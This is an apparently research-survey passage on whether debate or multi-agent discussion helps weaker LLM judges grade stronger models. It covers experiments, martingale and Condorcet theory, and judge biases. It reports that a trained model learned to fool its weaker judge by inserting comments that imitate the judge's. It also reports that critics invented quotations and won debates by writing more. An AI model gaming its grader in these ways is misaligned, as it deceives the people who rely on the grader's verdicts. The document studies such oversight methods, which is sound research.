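In newer experiments, researchers give the judge all the information it needs and test whether debate helps it check a stronger model's work. In February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako reported mostly negative results. They paired GPT-5-mini debaters with a GPT-5-nano judge, and Qwen3-8B debaters with a Qwen3-4B judge, on coding tasks and visual puzzles. After proposing answers, the debaters made two rounds of speeches. Debate led to less accurate verdicts than consultancy in 11 of 16 comparisons, equally accurate verdicts in four and more accurate verdicts in one. In nearly every case, the judge did at least as well when it saw the proposed answers without any speeches.

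The worst failures came when both debaters were wrong. On coding tasks with the GPT-5 models, the judge recognised this 62% of the time when each debater defended its answer separately, but only 11% when they debated each other. Elasky and Nakasako think two confident opponents answering each other's objections led the judge to assume that one of them was right.

Three months later, the same researchers and a third colleague found a clear benefit from debate with stronger models and a simpler format. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one model proposed an answer and a critic agreed or disagreed with it. The researchers scored the judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to performance on correct and incorrect answers, so a judge can't do well by accepting every answer. The table shows the gain over consultancy and, for a sample of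 correct verdicts, how often the judge did its own checking.

| Debaters and judge | Task | Gain in macro-F1 (points) | Judge checked: consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, judged by Opus 4.5 | logic | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged by Gemini 3 Flash | logic | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, judged by Qwen3.5-35B | code | +14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, judged by gpt-oss-20B | code | +1.4 | 82% → 31% |
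| Qwen3.5-35B, judged by Qwen3-4B | code | −0.2 | 67% → 53% |

The first three gains are statistically significant, although the gain for Qwen3.5-122B shrank to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. The last two differences are indistinguishable from zero.

In one successful case, a program was supposed to build a tree with a given number of nodes and a given sum of subtree sizes. The program incorrectly accepted a sum of 3 for three nodes. Without a critic, the judge tried the sample inputs and approved the program. The critic pointed out that the sum for n nodes must be at least 2n − 1, which is 5 for three nodes. The judge worked through this example and changed its verdict.

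In a case with the gpt-oss models, the critic also correctly said that the program failed when the input was zero. The judge approved the program, wrongly claiming that it handled zero as a special case. A second or third round would be unlikely to help a judge that doesn't check the first objection.

In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal describe the overall pattern as a capabilities threshold that the judge must clear for debate to help. The coding results fit this description, since debate helped only the strongest of the three judges, which could solve 65% of the problems on its own. The other two could solve 59% and 52%. But the two logic judges solved 13% and 29% of their puzzles and benefited greatly, so a judge's ability to solve the task does not set the threshold.

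The paper gives a more precise condition, which is that the critic must be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge must check what the critic says. The three pairings that improved met both parts of this condition, and the other two met neither. With only five pairings, though, the experiment can't show which part matters more, or whether pairings met both because their models were more capable.

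Elasky and colleagues compared the critic's opening statement alone with a full debate that added two rounds of speeches. In the three pairings that benefited, the judge gave the same verdict either way 94% to 99% of the time, and the full debate was no more accurate. They did not test a single round of speeches or more than two. Their results support stopping after one critique, but don't show whether a much longer debate would do harm.

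### Where a rebuttal did help

A rebuttal can be more useful when the debaters are learning from the judge's verdicts. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model to solve maths problems, with a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judging which solutions to reward. Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge, for example by inserting comments made to look like the judge's, and its solutions became less accurate. When a critic spoke once, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic, and stayed near its peak as training continued.

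In early tests with the normal judge, letting the model answer the critic didn't improve results further. Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. With this judge, one critique was better than none, and adding a rebuttal was better still, raising the model's accuracy almost to the level it reached with the normal judge and a single critique.

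This result may be compatible with the 2024 finding that weak judges do worse in longer debates, because the two experiments cover different lengths. The longest debate in Kenton and colleagues' experiment had three speeches: a solution, a critique and a rebuttal. GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy fell only after two rounds of two speeches each. A weak judge's accuracy could easily rise with a third speech and fall after the fourth.

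The extra turn did not make the debaters more honest. The critic often invented quotations, and the rebuttals used capital letters and accusations. Kenton and colleagues had to cap each critique at 150 words because, in early tests, a critic with no word limit won almost every debate by writing more.

A smaller experiment, Arcadia Alignment's *debate with self play best of n optimization*, found that the value of a rebuttal depends on the task. Claude Sonnet 4.6 generated many solutions to each problem, and the experimenters measured how often the ones favoured by weaker judges were correct. Adding a rebuttal after the critique raised this figure on programming problems and visual puzzles but lowered it on formal mathematical proofs. The main results cover only 28 problems, so the differences between tasks may not replicate. Both this experiment and the training experiment measure the quality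 of the solutions the judge approves. A judge can improve those solutions without becoming more accurate, so neither experiment directly shows how many rounds a grader needs.

### Advocates against a simple vote

Alongside their main tests of peer discussion, Hu and colleagues compared advocate debate with the initial vote of a peer panel, which none of the results so far do. They used an older adversarial design in which debaters argue for and against a position and a judge decides. Gemini-2.0-Flash filled every role.

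| Accuracy (%) | One judge | Initial vote of seven | Adversarial debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench | 63.7 | 66.1 | 60.7 |
| LLMBar | 76.7 | 77.8 | 73.9 |
| TruthfulQA | 69.5 | 72.0 | 70.9 |
| MLLM-Judge | 67.5 | 68.0 | 64.2 |
| JudgeAnything | 81.6 | 83.5 | 71.7 |

Adversarial debate was less accurate than the initial vote on all five benchmarks, by 5.2 points on average. The vote combines seven opinions, but the debate was also less accurate than a single judge on every benchmark except TruthfulQA. Hu and colleagues suggest that the format gives the wrong and right sides equal opportunity to persuade the judge. They did not test this explanation, and they don't report accuracy by round, so a shorter debate might have reduced accuracy less.

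The debaters in the story experiment also had assigned sides and still helped the judges, so assigned sides can't be the whole problem. Those judges couldn't read the story, so they could learn something new even from a one-sided speech. Gemini-2.0-Flash could already see both answers it was comparing, and an advocate for the worse one could offer little except arguments for the wrong choice. The critics that helped in Elasky and colleagues' experiment were free to agree with a correct answer.

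### Why the two designs need separate figures

Advocate debate and peer discussion both tend to produce their gains early, but the sizes of those gains aren't comparable. Lin and colleagues' first-round gain of 0.125 is measured against a single small model judging alone, and a vote among several Qwen3-14B judges might have achieved part of it without any debate. Peer panels' gains are measured against an initial vote, so averaging the 0.125 with them would make discussion look more valuable to a panel than it is.

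A rule that stops when everyone agrees will end most peer discussions within a few rounds, but it will never end a debate between advocates with fixed sides, like those in the trial-style D3 system.

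## What does theory predict about extra rounds?

Theory gives no general reason to expect extra rounds of peer discussion to help. At NeurIPS 2025, Hu and colleagues presented a proof that accuracy rises in every round, while Choi and colleagues presented a proof that a judge's expected belief in the right answer never changes. Both proofs depend on assumptions that real panels violate, but together they help to show that discussion beats the initial vote only if judges who are right are considerably more persuasive than judges who are wrong. This is because a panel that reaches agreement through discussion loses the benefit of independent votes.

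### A proof that accuracy rises in every round

Hu and colleagues model discussion with "latent concepts", which are different ways of understanding a task. In the earlier example about the days between two dates, one concept is that the better answer is the one with the right number. Another is that it is the one with the fuller explanation. A judge doesn't know which concept is right, but treats every response it reads as evidence and updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule:

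P(concept | task, responses) ∝ P(concept) × P(task | concept) × P(response 1 | concept) × … × P(response n | concept)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". Suppose a judge at first thinks the two concepts are equally likely. Judge 3's remark about the leap year is four times as likely to come from someone with the right concept, and the other two responses are each 1.5 times as likely to come from someone with the wrong one. The odds in favour of the right concept become 4 / (1.5 × 1.5), or 1.78 to 1. Judge 3's remark therefore outweighs the other two responses combined, and the judge's belief in the right concept rises from 50% to 64%.

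The proof needs several assumptions. The right concept must fit the task best and make a right verdict more likely, and no judge may rule it out in advance. The judges' responses must also be independent of one another once the concept is fixed. Finally, at least one response in round 0 must fit the right concept better than any other, so that the discussion has a correct line of reasoning to spread. The argument then has four steps:

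1. A response that fits the right concept best strengthens the judges' belief in that concept.
2. A judge with a stronger belief in the right concept is more likely to give the right verdict.
3. Round 0 contains such a response, so average accuracy rises in round 1 and, by the same reasoning, in every later round.
4. A vote is about as accurate as the average judge, so the final vote beats the initial vote.

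### Gaps in the proof

The theorem behind the first step compares sets of responses that include a well-fitting one with sets that don't. It doesn't compare successive rounds, so it can't show that accuracy keeps rising. If the two weaker responses in the example were each 2.5 times as likely under the wrong concept, the probability the judge assigns to the right one would fall from 50% to 39%, even with the leap-year remark in its input.

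The independence assumption also fails once the judges have read one another. Suppose one judge makes an argument that is twice as likely under the wrong concept, and two others repeat it in the next round. The formula multiplies the odds of the wrong concept by 2 three times, for a factor of 8, although the repeats add no new evidence. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that independence may fail when judges copy or refer to one another, as judges do in a discussion.

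Estornell and Liu introduced the latent-concept model in *Multi-LLM Debate* (2024) and drew much more pessimistic conclusions from it. They proved that as a panel of identical LLMs grows, the chance of a round changing which concept they find most likely approaches zero. If enough responses share a concept, they outweigh the other responses and even the task itself. And the more LLMs share a misconception, the lower the panel's expected final accuracy. The first two results describe very large panels, so they don't rule out a gain with seven judges, but they do show that the latent-concept model doesn't by itself imply that discussion helps.

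The most serious gap is in the comparison with the initial vote. If five independent judges choose between two labels and each is right 60% of the time, exactly three are right 34.6% of the time, four 25.9% and five 7.8%. The majority is therefore right 68.3% of the time, which is 8.3 points better than the average judge.

Hu and colleagues include an error term for this difference and expect it to become negligible in large panels. With independent judges, the difference grows instead. If each judge is right 60% of the time, a vote of seven judges is right 71.0% of the time and a vote of 101 is right about 98% of the time. Voting is useful precisely when it is more accurate than the average judge, so a proof that ignores the difference leaves out most of the gain that discussion has to beat. In the panel of five, average accuracy could rise every round and the final vote could still be less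 accurate than the initial one.

### A proof that nothing changes on average

Choi and colleagues model each judge's belief as a tally of support for each possible answer. The judge's belief in an answer is that answer's share of the tally, and the judge gives the answer with that probability. After each round, the judge adds one to the tally for every answer it has seen, including its own. Mathematically, the tally is the set of parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, and adding the counts is a Bayesian update:

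new tally for an answer = old tally + number of judges who gave that answer

Suppose every judge's tally is 3 to 2 in favour of the right answer, which is a belief of 0.6. Five judges answer, each with a 0.6 chance of being right, so the expected number of right answers is 3. The expected new belief is (3 + 3) / (5 + 5), or 0.6 again. The actual belief can still move a long way in a single discussion:

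| Right answers among the five | Probability | New belief |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 0.3 |
| 1 | 7.7% | 0.4 |
| 2 | 23.0% | 0.5 |
| 3 | 34.6% | 0.6 |
| 4 | 25.9% | 0.7 |
| 5 | 7.8% | 0.8 |

Such a quantity is called a martingale, which means that its expected next value, given everything that has happened so far, equals its current value. The standard example is a gambler's money in a fair game. The gambler may win or lose a lot, but playing more rounds doesn't improve the expected result.

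The theorem applies only if each judge's belief equals the average belief of the judges whose answers it sees. This holds for copies of one model that all see one another's answers, since they start with the same tally and add the same counts. It can fail in a panel of different models. Suppose one judge has a belief of 0.8 based on a tally of 20, and two others have beliefs of 0.5 based on tallies of 5. After one round, the panel's average belief is expected to rise from 0.60 to about 0.62, because the better judge has a larger tally and so its belief changes less. The average would fall if the worse judges had the larger tallies.

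The counting model also suggests why most changes come early. A tally of 5 is easier to shift than a tally of 10 or 15. In the example, a judge's belief typically moves up or down by about 11 points in round 1, 7 in round 2 and 5 in round 3.

### What the counting model leaves out

In the model, judges count one another's answers but ignore the quality of the reasons. Judge 3's remark about the leap year adds one to the count, just as a guess would. The theorem's conclusion therefore nearly restates its assumption, because judges who ignore reasons can't learn from them. Choi and colleagues suggest that weighted scores could replace the counts, but their theorem doesn't cover weights that favour better arguments.

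The model also underestimates how quickly judges come to agree. After a 3-to-2 split, each judge in the example still has about a 40% chance of giving the minority answer, so the model predicts that the panel will keep splitting. But the panels that Hu and colleagues tested were unanimous on most items by round 2. The model assumes that judges add their peers' answers to a tally, and real judges evidently respond to their peers more strongly than that.

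The evidence for the martingale is mixed. In the most direct test, Choi and colleagues took panels partway through a discussion of formal logic questions, ran the next round five times and compared average accuracy before and after. Across six such comparisons with Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy changed little, by between −0.5 and +2.3 points. They also show that average accuracy stays nearly flat across rounds on most benchmarks, but those curves begin after the first exchange and so leave out its effect. On arithmetic, a single copy of Qwen was right 81.4% of the time, while the average participant was right only 54.0% of the time after round 1. That drop is far too large for a process that leaves expected accuracy unchanged.

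### Why agreement can make the vote worse

The panel's vote can become less accurate even if the average judge's accuracy stays constant, though neither paper works out this consequence. In a unanimous panel, the vote is right exactly when each judge is right, so the panel is only as accurate as its average judge. If discussion makes the five judges unanimous without raising their average accuracy, the panel's accuracy falls from 68.3% to 60%.

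This would happen, for example, if everyone adopted the answer of one judge picked at random. If everyone instead adopted the majority answer, the average judge would improve to 68.3% and the panel's accuracy would not change. Following the majority can therefore preserve the initial vote, but not improve on it. Choi and colleagues tried two such rules with Qwen2.5-7B, one that let judges keep an answer if it matched the majority and one that made them adopt the majority answer 30% of the time. After five rounds, average accuracy was 75.2% and 75.8%, better than ordinary discussion but below the initial vote's 76.9%.

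The counting model predicts a smaller loss because its judges don't become unanimous. In the example with a 3-to-2 tally, the majority vote's accuracy falls from 68.3% to 66.7% after round 1 and 66.2% after round 2, while the average belief stays at 60%. The effect reverses on items where most judges are wrong, but a panel that is usually right still loses accuracy overall. If each judge is right 40% of the time, random copying raises the panel's accuracy from 31.7% to 40%.

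The underlying problem is the loss of independence. The Condorcet jury theorem's promise that adding judges makes the majority vote more reliable depends on independent errors, and *Bridging Dependence* (2026) notes that correlated errors can erode or even reverse the vote's advantage. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives a formula for how much the share of right votes varies when n judges are each right with probability p and the correlation between them is ρ:

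variance = p(1 − p) / n × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Dividing n by the last bracket gives the number of independent judges whose vote share would vary as much as the panel's. Five judges count as five if their votes are uncorrelated, as 1.7 if the correlation is 0.5, and as one if it is 1. Discussion pushes the correlation towards 1, where every judge's vote repeats the same information.

When judges are independent, a larger majority is also more likely to be right. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives the probability that the majority is right as 1 / (1 + (q/p)^d), where p is each judge's probability of being right, q is 1 − p and d is the majority's margin in votes. If five judges are each right 60% of the time, a 3-to-2 majority is right 60% of the time, a 4-to-1 majority 77% and a unanimous one 88%. But if the judges became unanimous by copying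 one another at random, their verdict would be right only 60% of the time.

Copies of the same model share many errors before they discuss anything, so they have less independence to lose. This helps reconcile the two papers' experiments. In Hu and colleagues' panels, the initial vote of seven was on average only 1.2 points more accurate than a single judge. In Choi and colleagues' main tests, which mostly involved question answering, the vote of five was 4.9 points more accurate than a single copy of Qwen2.5-7B and 10.4 points more accurate than a single copy of Llama-3.1-8B. Discussion that only produced agreement would lower accuracy by about a point in Hu and colleagues' panels and by five to ten points in Choi and colleagues' tests.

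On the four grading benchmarks, Hu and colleagues' panels were about 2.1 points more accurate after discussion than a single judge. Most panels ended up unanimous, so the average judge probably improved by roughly two points, which suggests that right answers spread somewhat more easily than wrong ones. The gain is small and the individual results are noisy, but it is evidence against a strictly neutral process in grading.

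### How persuasive the right judges must be

A hypothetical calculation shows how large an advantage the right judges need. Suppose five judges, each right 60% of the time, always discuss until they agree, and each side's chance of winning is proportional to its number of judges times their persuasiveness. If two of the five are right and each is twice as persuasive as a wrong judge, the right side wins with probability 4 / (4 + 3), or 57%.

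| Persuasiveness of a right judge compared with a wrong one | Panel's accuracy after discussion |
|---|---|
| equal | 60.0% |
| 1.5 times | 67.5% |
| 2 times | 72.5% |
| 3 times | 78.6% |

Discussion leaves the panel as accurate as its initial vote, at 68.3%, when a correct judge is about 1.6 times as persuasive as a wrong one. If the advantage is smaller, discussion makes the panel's verdict less accurate even though it improves the average judge.

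Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Debate Helps*, give a more general account that doesn't depend on how the judges persuade one another. They split the items into three groups and add up the effects of discussion on each:

gain over the initial vote = (share of items where the vote is wrong but some judge is right × rescue rate) + (share where no judge is right × discovery rate) − (share where the vote is right × damage rate)

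For five independent judges, each 60% accurate, the three shares are 30.7%, 1.0% and 68.3%. To raise accuracy, discussion must therefore rescue wrong verdicts at more than about 2.2 times the rate at which it damages right ones. If it damages 10% of right verdicts, it must rescue more than 22% of the wrong ones. Random copying lowers accuracy because it rescues 10.8 verdicts per 100 items and damages 19.0.

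*Minority Sentinel* (He, 2026) found that when three different models disagreed, the minority was right about a quarter of the time. Always picking the right side would have raised accuracy by ten percentage points. But the majority was right in many of the other disagreements, so a discussion that simply made minorities more influential would have lost many of those correct verdicts.

Damage also becomes more likely if judges change their minds together. *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (2026) includes a calculation for three participants who each abandon a right answer with probability α. If they do so independently, the chance that at least two abandon it is 3α² − 2α³, which is 10.4% when α is 20%. If the same misleading argument always leads all three to abandon it together, the chance is 20%. According to the paper, real revisions are correlated because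 the participants share the question and the prompts.

### Models in which discussion helps

Several papers from 2026 try to identify when discussion does better than a martingale. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (Yoa, Sim and colleagues, 2026) argues that the two NeurIPS theorems are compatible because they describe different conditions: discussion is neutral when participants are alike and treat one another's answers alike, but it corrects errors when someone offers correct reasoning that the others can recognise.

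The second half of that condition matters more. Among five independent judges who are each right 60% of the time, at least one is right on 99% of items, so discussion would rarely fail because no judge had the right answer. To prove that their method helps, Yoa and colleagues assume that a participant who sees correct reasoning becomes more likely to answer correctly, and that discussion does no harm on average when no such reasoning appears. The proof therefore assumes most of what the two theorems disagree about. It also compares the method with a single model, not with an initial vote.

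*Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds confidence to the counting model. Each participant states how sure it is, and the others give more weight to confident answers. Suppose three judges are right with a confidence of 0.8 and two are wrong with a confidence of 0.5. A judge with a tally of 3 to 2 for the right answer then raises its belief in that answer from 60% to (3 + 2.4) / (5 + 3.4), or 64%. If the two confidence levels are swapped, its belief falls to 56%. Zhu and colleagues prove that expected belief in the right answer rises over the rounds if confidence correlates with correctness, which makes the process a submartingale.

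Language models often sound confident when they are wrong, so Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B to state their confidence more accurately and to use other models' stated confidence. Across eight question-answering benchmarks, discussion among the trained models was more accurate than the untrained models' initial vote, by an average of 1.6 points for Qwen and 2.2 for Llama. Ordinary discussion was less accurate than that vote, by 3.6 points for Qwen and 1.6 for Llama. Some of the benefit comes from the training itself. In a version that began with more varied answers, adding the confidence reward to otherwise similar training raised accuracy by 2.0 points for Qwen and 1.3 for Llama. An untrained panel that merely attaches confidence scores to its verdicts may not see the same gains.

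More varied starting answers might also help. Zhu and colleagues show that they can make success more likely because the right answer is more often among them. This should matter less when a panel chooses between two labels, because at least one judge usually picks the right one anyway. Hu and colleagues tried a related method from Estornell and Liu, passing on only the five most varied of seven responses after each round. Accuracy rose in 10 of 22 pairings of model and benchmark and fell in the other 12. Hu and colleagues suggest that judging tasks have too few possible answers and lines of reasoning for the method to help.

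Zhao and colleagues extend the counting model to include evidence from checking the answers. They prove that this evidence increases a judge's belief in the right answer only if the share favouring that answer exceeds the judge's current belief. For example, if the tally is 6 to 4 for the right answer and checking adds two votes' worth of evenly split evidence, the judge's belief falls from 60% to 58%. If a judge is already 90% sure of the right answer, more than 90% of the new evidence must support it to increase that belief, so the required share rises as the panel improves.

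In their experiments, discussion brought no clear gain in accuracy with Qwen2.5-3B but a lasting one with the newer Qwen3-4B. Three rounds among four Qwen3-4B participants averaged 74.8% accuracy on eight sets of questions, compared with 71.6% for a vote of 20 independent answers. However, a single subject with 60 questions accounted for 2.5 points of that 3.2-point difference. The result is only weak evidence that more capable models recognise good reasons more often.

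A small change in how strongly wrong answers mislead the judges who read them can turn a predicted gain in accuracy into a loss. *Multi-Agent Debate with Memory Masking* (2026) models a participant's chance of being right after the first exchange as e^(−αw), where w is the number of wrong answers it has read and α sets how much each one lowers that chance. For five judges with an initial accuracy of 60%, average accuracy rises to 68.6% if α is 0.2 and falls to 57.9% if α is 0.3. The model doesn't give the value of α for a particular panel, so someone has to measure the effect of the first round.

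The counting model implies that each round should add less than the one before, even when discussion helps. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) extends the model with a "private critique", the participant's own assessment of what it has read, and shows that belief in the right answer tends to rise if training makes this critique favour the truth. If the critique adds one vote for the right answer in every round, on top of the five judges' answers, a judge who starts from a 3 to 2 tally for the right answer has an expected belief that rises from 60% to 63.6%, 65.8%, 67.3% and 68.4% over four rounds. The average judge therefore needs four rounds of consistently helpful discussion to become as accurate as the initial vote was.

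## Why do judges sometimes get worse as they talk?

Discussion lowers a panel's accuracy when judges change more verdicts from right to wrong than from wrong to right. Experiments suggest this happens because judges react more to irrelevant features of the prompt, abandon right answers that no other judge shares, and rarely undo a mistake once they agree on it. Much of the damage starts at the first exchange. The simple remedies researchers have tried reduce the damage, but they haven't reliably made discussion more accurate than the initial vote.

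### Bias rises after the first exchange

*Judging with Many Minds* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether debate makes a judge easier to sway. A judge scored two answers, a critic challenged the scores and gave its own, and the judge then kept or revised its verdict. The debate ran for three rounds. The prompt encouraged the critic to disagree, so the design is closer to advocate debate than to a panel of peers. The study used nine pairings of judge and critic, drawn from R1-Distilled-Qwen-32B, GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3.

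The researchers ran each comparison normally and again with a changed prompt, then counted how often the verdict stayed the same. Each change tests for a different bias:

- Position bias is a preference for an answer because of where it appears. The researchers swapped the order of the answers.
- Verbosity bias is a preference for longer answers. They padded the second answer without trying to improve it.
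- Bandwagon bias is a tendency to follow the crowd. They added a sentence saying that most people preferred one of the answers.
- Chain-of-thought bias is a change of verdict when the judge works through the task itself before assessing the answers. They added that step.

The table averages results over the nine pairings and two benchmarks, which contain 919 pairs of answers. The last column shows results for a different design, in which several models judge independently and another model reviews their verdicts.

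| Bias | Same verdict without debate (%) | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | One reviewer: change from a single judge (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 78.1 | 68.7 | 68.6 | 69.0 | +0.1 |
| Verbosity | 74.1 | 65.7 | 65.3 | 65.9 | −1.1 |
| Chain-of-thought | 83.1 | 72.1 | 72.6 | 72.7 | −2.0 |
| Bandwagon | 73.2 | 68.8 | 68.6 | 69.1 | −2.6 |

Consistency fell by 4 to 11 points in round 1 and then barely changed. The drop depended heavily on the critic. On one benchmark, R1-Distilled-Qwen's consistency under swapped answers fell from 77% to 59% with DeepSeek-V3 as the critic, but only to 75% with Llama.

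These figures measure stability, not accuracy, and a judge that reasons through the task first may change its verdict for the better. Some of the drop may also be noise, because a critic that tries to disagree could persuade the judge in one run and fail in the next, regardless of the prompt.

Noise probably doesn't fully explain position bias, though. Ma and colleagues also tried a critic based on Qwen1.5-32B, modified so that the order of the answers could not affect it. On the same benchmark, GPT-4o-mini's consistency was 79% without debate and 67% after one round with an ordinary GPT-4o-mini critic. With the modified critic, it was 82% after round 1 and 83% after round 3. Llama's consistency on the other benchmark still fell, from 82% without debate to 79% after three rounds with the modified critic. The method also requires access to the critic's internal workings, and it addresses only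 position bias.

The reviewer design was more resistant, perhaps because the models that supply the verdicts never debate one another. The reviewer either picks one of their verdicts or writes its own. When GPT-4o-mini was given the verdicts of all four models and wrote its own, its consistency when the answers were swapped rose from 79% to 85% on one benchmark. With only two verdicts, the reviewer was usually slightly less consistent than a single judge.

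Newer judges may be more consistent before discussion begins. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025), turning on a model's explicit reasoning, without any discussion, raised average consistency from 83–91% to 91–94%, excluding verbosity bias. But R1-Distilled-Qwen, which also reasons before it answers, became less consistent when it debated a copy of itself. Its consistency when the answers were swapped fell from 77% to 70%.

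### Right answers that turn wrong

Less stable verdicts lower accuracy only if more of them change from right to wrong than from wrong to right. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) studied the direction of these changes in panels of three, made up of ten combinations of GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. In each of five runs, each panel answered 100 questions per benchmark and discussed them for two rounds. The table compares the final vote with the initial one.

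| Benchmark | Panels that improved | Panels that got worse | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common sense | 0 | 10 | −3.4 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 3 | 7 | −3.4 |
| Grade-school maths | 6 | 4 | +0.3 |

The largest drop in accuracy was 12 points, from 40% to 28%, for a group of one Llama and two Mistral models on general knowledge. Many of the smaller changes are within the margin of error. A group can get worse even when most of its models are the stronger ones. Two GPT-4o-mini models with one Mistral lost between 0.4 and 2.2 points on each benchmark.

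Wynn and colleagues found that participants switched from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right. The more peers shared a participant's right answer, the less likely the participant was to give it up. Some participants kept a right answer in round 1 but gave it up in round 2, when they still disagreed with the others.

*Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (Wu, Li and Li, 2025) measured these switches on logic puzzles. Each character always told the truth, always lied or could do either, and the agents had to work out which type each character was. The agents discussed one character at a time, then decided whether to revise their answers.

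Participants that began in a correct majority ended up correct more than 97% of the time. Those facing a wrong majority ended up correct much less often, and the rate varied widely by model, from 34.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 30.0% for GPT-5 mini down to 3.6% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

Discussion can lower accuracy even when judges rarely abandon right answers, because an accurate panel has many more right answers to lose than wrong ones to correct. Suppose a participant starts in a right majority on 80 of 100 items and in a wrong majority on the other 20. If it abandons 3% of its right answers, it loses 2.4. If it also corrects 34.4% of its wrong answers, it gains 6.9, for a net gain of 4.5. If it corrects only 3.6% of them, it gains 0.7, for a net loss of 1.7. The marginal gain of a round is also corrections minus losses, but counted for the panel's vote instead of one participant's answers.

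On balance, discussion helped on the puzzles, raising the share that the vote solved completely from 17% to 69% for four-character puzzles and from 3% to 36% for eight-character puzzles. But the initial vote was an unusually weak baseline. The average participant solved 35% of the four-character puzzles alone, compared with the vote's 17%, so weaker models had probably outvoted stronger ones. A second full pass through the discussion had no statistically significant effect.

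*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* reports how often the majority's answer changed between the start and end of a discussion, as a percentage of all discussions. The models ranged from Llama-3.2-3B to GPT-OSS-120B.

| Question set | Wrong majority corrected | Right majority spoiled | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance (FinQA) | 12.8 | 2.0 | +10.8 |
| Combining facts (HotpotQA) | 24.9 | 4.8 | +20.1 |
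| Combining facts (MuSiQue) | 16.3 | 1.8 | +14.5 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 13.2 | 1.4 | +11.8 |
| Medicine (MedQA) | 56.2 | 0.4 | +55.8 |
| Ethical judgement (Ethics) | 3.3 | 12.3 | −9.0 |

The medical result is hard to generalise from because only 7% of the initial majorities were right, so almost all of them needed correcting. The ethics result matters more for grading because its participants, like graders, had to judge a case instead of working out an answer. Their initial majority was right 70.5% of the time, and their final answer was right 61.5% of the time. A minority that began with the right answer changed the outcome in 1.9% of discussions and failed to in 28.8%.

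Discussion may help when participants can check one another's claims, which would explain most of these results. Claims about a logic puzzle, a calculation or a document are easier to check than claims about common sense or ethics. If this explanation is right, a panel grading mathematical solutions should gain more from discussion than one choosing the more helpful reply. It doesn't easily explain the results on general knowledge, where discussion lowered accuracy in most of Wynn and colleagues' panels but raised it in the 2026 study. The models also differed between the experiments, and weaker models may be less able to check a claim even when the evidence is available.

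### Mistakes that survive a long discussion

The study of communication failures also examined 3,211 discussions that ended in a wrong answer. Language models labelled the errors in each discussion, and their labels agreed well with human labels on a sample of 200. Individual reasoning errors were most common in the independent answers. After the first exchange, which the paper counts as round 2, they became less common and premature agreement increased. In later rounds, the typical failure was leaving an earlier mistake uncorrected.

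Reasoning errors were equally common in failed and successful discussions, appearing in 35% of each. Participants kept a wrong understanding of the question in 60% of failed discussions and 8% of successful ones, and they agreed too early in 71% of failed discussions and 20% of successful ones. These differences are partly unavoidable, because a panel that keeps a wrong understanding will usually reach a wrong answer. Still, the equal rates of reasoning errors suggest that recovering from mistakes matters more than avoiding them at the start.

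Judges can also abandon a right answer when their discussion drifts to other topics. In the earlier example about the days between two dates, they might accept the leap-year correction in round 1, compare how clearly the answers are explained in round 2, and return to the wrong answer in round 3, even though nobody has refuted the correction.

Early agreement seems to make later corrections less effective. When participants agreed too early, they later ignored a correction in 16.5% of discussions, 1.6 times the rate in comparable discussions without early agreement. They also ignored the result of a tool, such as a search, 2.8 times as often. When the panel's answer swung back and forth, someone later misread the question 1.4 times as often, which suggests that participants were losing track of the task. Difficult questions could cause both the earlier and the later error, so the first may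 not have caused the second.

Participants often corrected a misread question or an unsupported assumption before the discussion ended, but drift, early agreement and a wrong understanding of the task were more likely to last until the final round. Another round therefore seems more useful for fixing a specific mistake than for correcting a panel that has agreed on the wrong approach. For such a panel, the paper recommends having someone reconsider the question independently instead of continuing the discussion.

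### Attempts to protect right answers

The most effective intervention that Choi and colleagues tested was to lock in a participant's answer for the rest of the discussion once it was right. With Qwen2.5-7B, average accuracy after five rounds was 82.9%, compared with 76.9% for the initial vote. A deployed grader can't use this method because it requires having the right answer already. The gain also doesn't show that participants persuaded one another, because even a participant that guessed at random would eventually hit the right answer and be locked into it.

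Their two practical versions, the majority-following rules described in the section on theory, use the majority answer as a substitute. Both prevented most of the accuracy loss seen in ordinary discussion but were still less accurate than the initial vote on average. On the preference labels, the task closest to grading, both scored 49.7% after five rounds, compared with 48.7% for the initial vote and 50.7% for ordinary discussion. Each of those differences is three verdicts out of 300, far too few to favour any of the methods.

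Promising the models a payoff did not help either. Wynn and colleagues told them that they would earn a payoff for each right answer and should maximise it. The models did not give up right answers significantly less often, and in many cases they gave them up more often.

Hiding who wrote each answer does change behaviour. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, measured how often a participant took a peer's answer when the two disagreed, and how often it kept its own. They extended their earlier model, in which each participant keeps a tally of support for each answer, by giving different weights to its own answer and to a peer's:

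rate of taking the peer's answer − rate of keeping its own = [(tally for the peer's answer − tally for its own) + (weight on the peer − weight on itself)] / new total

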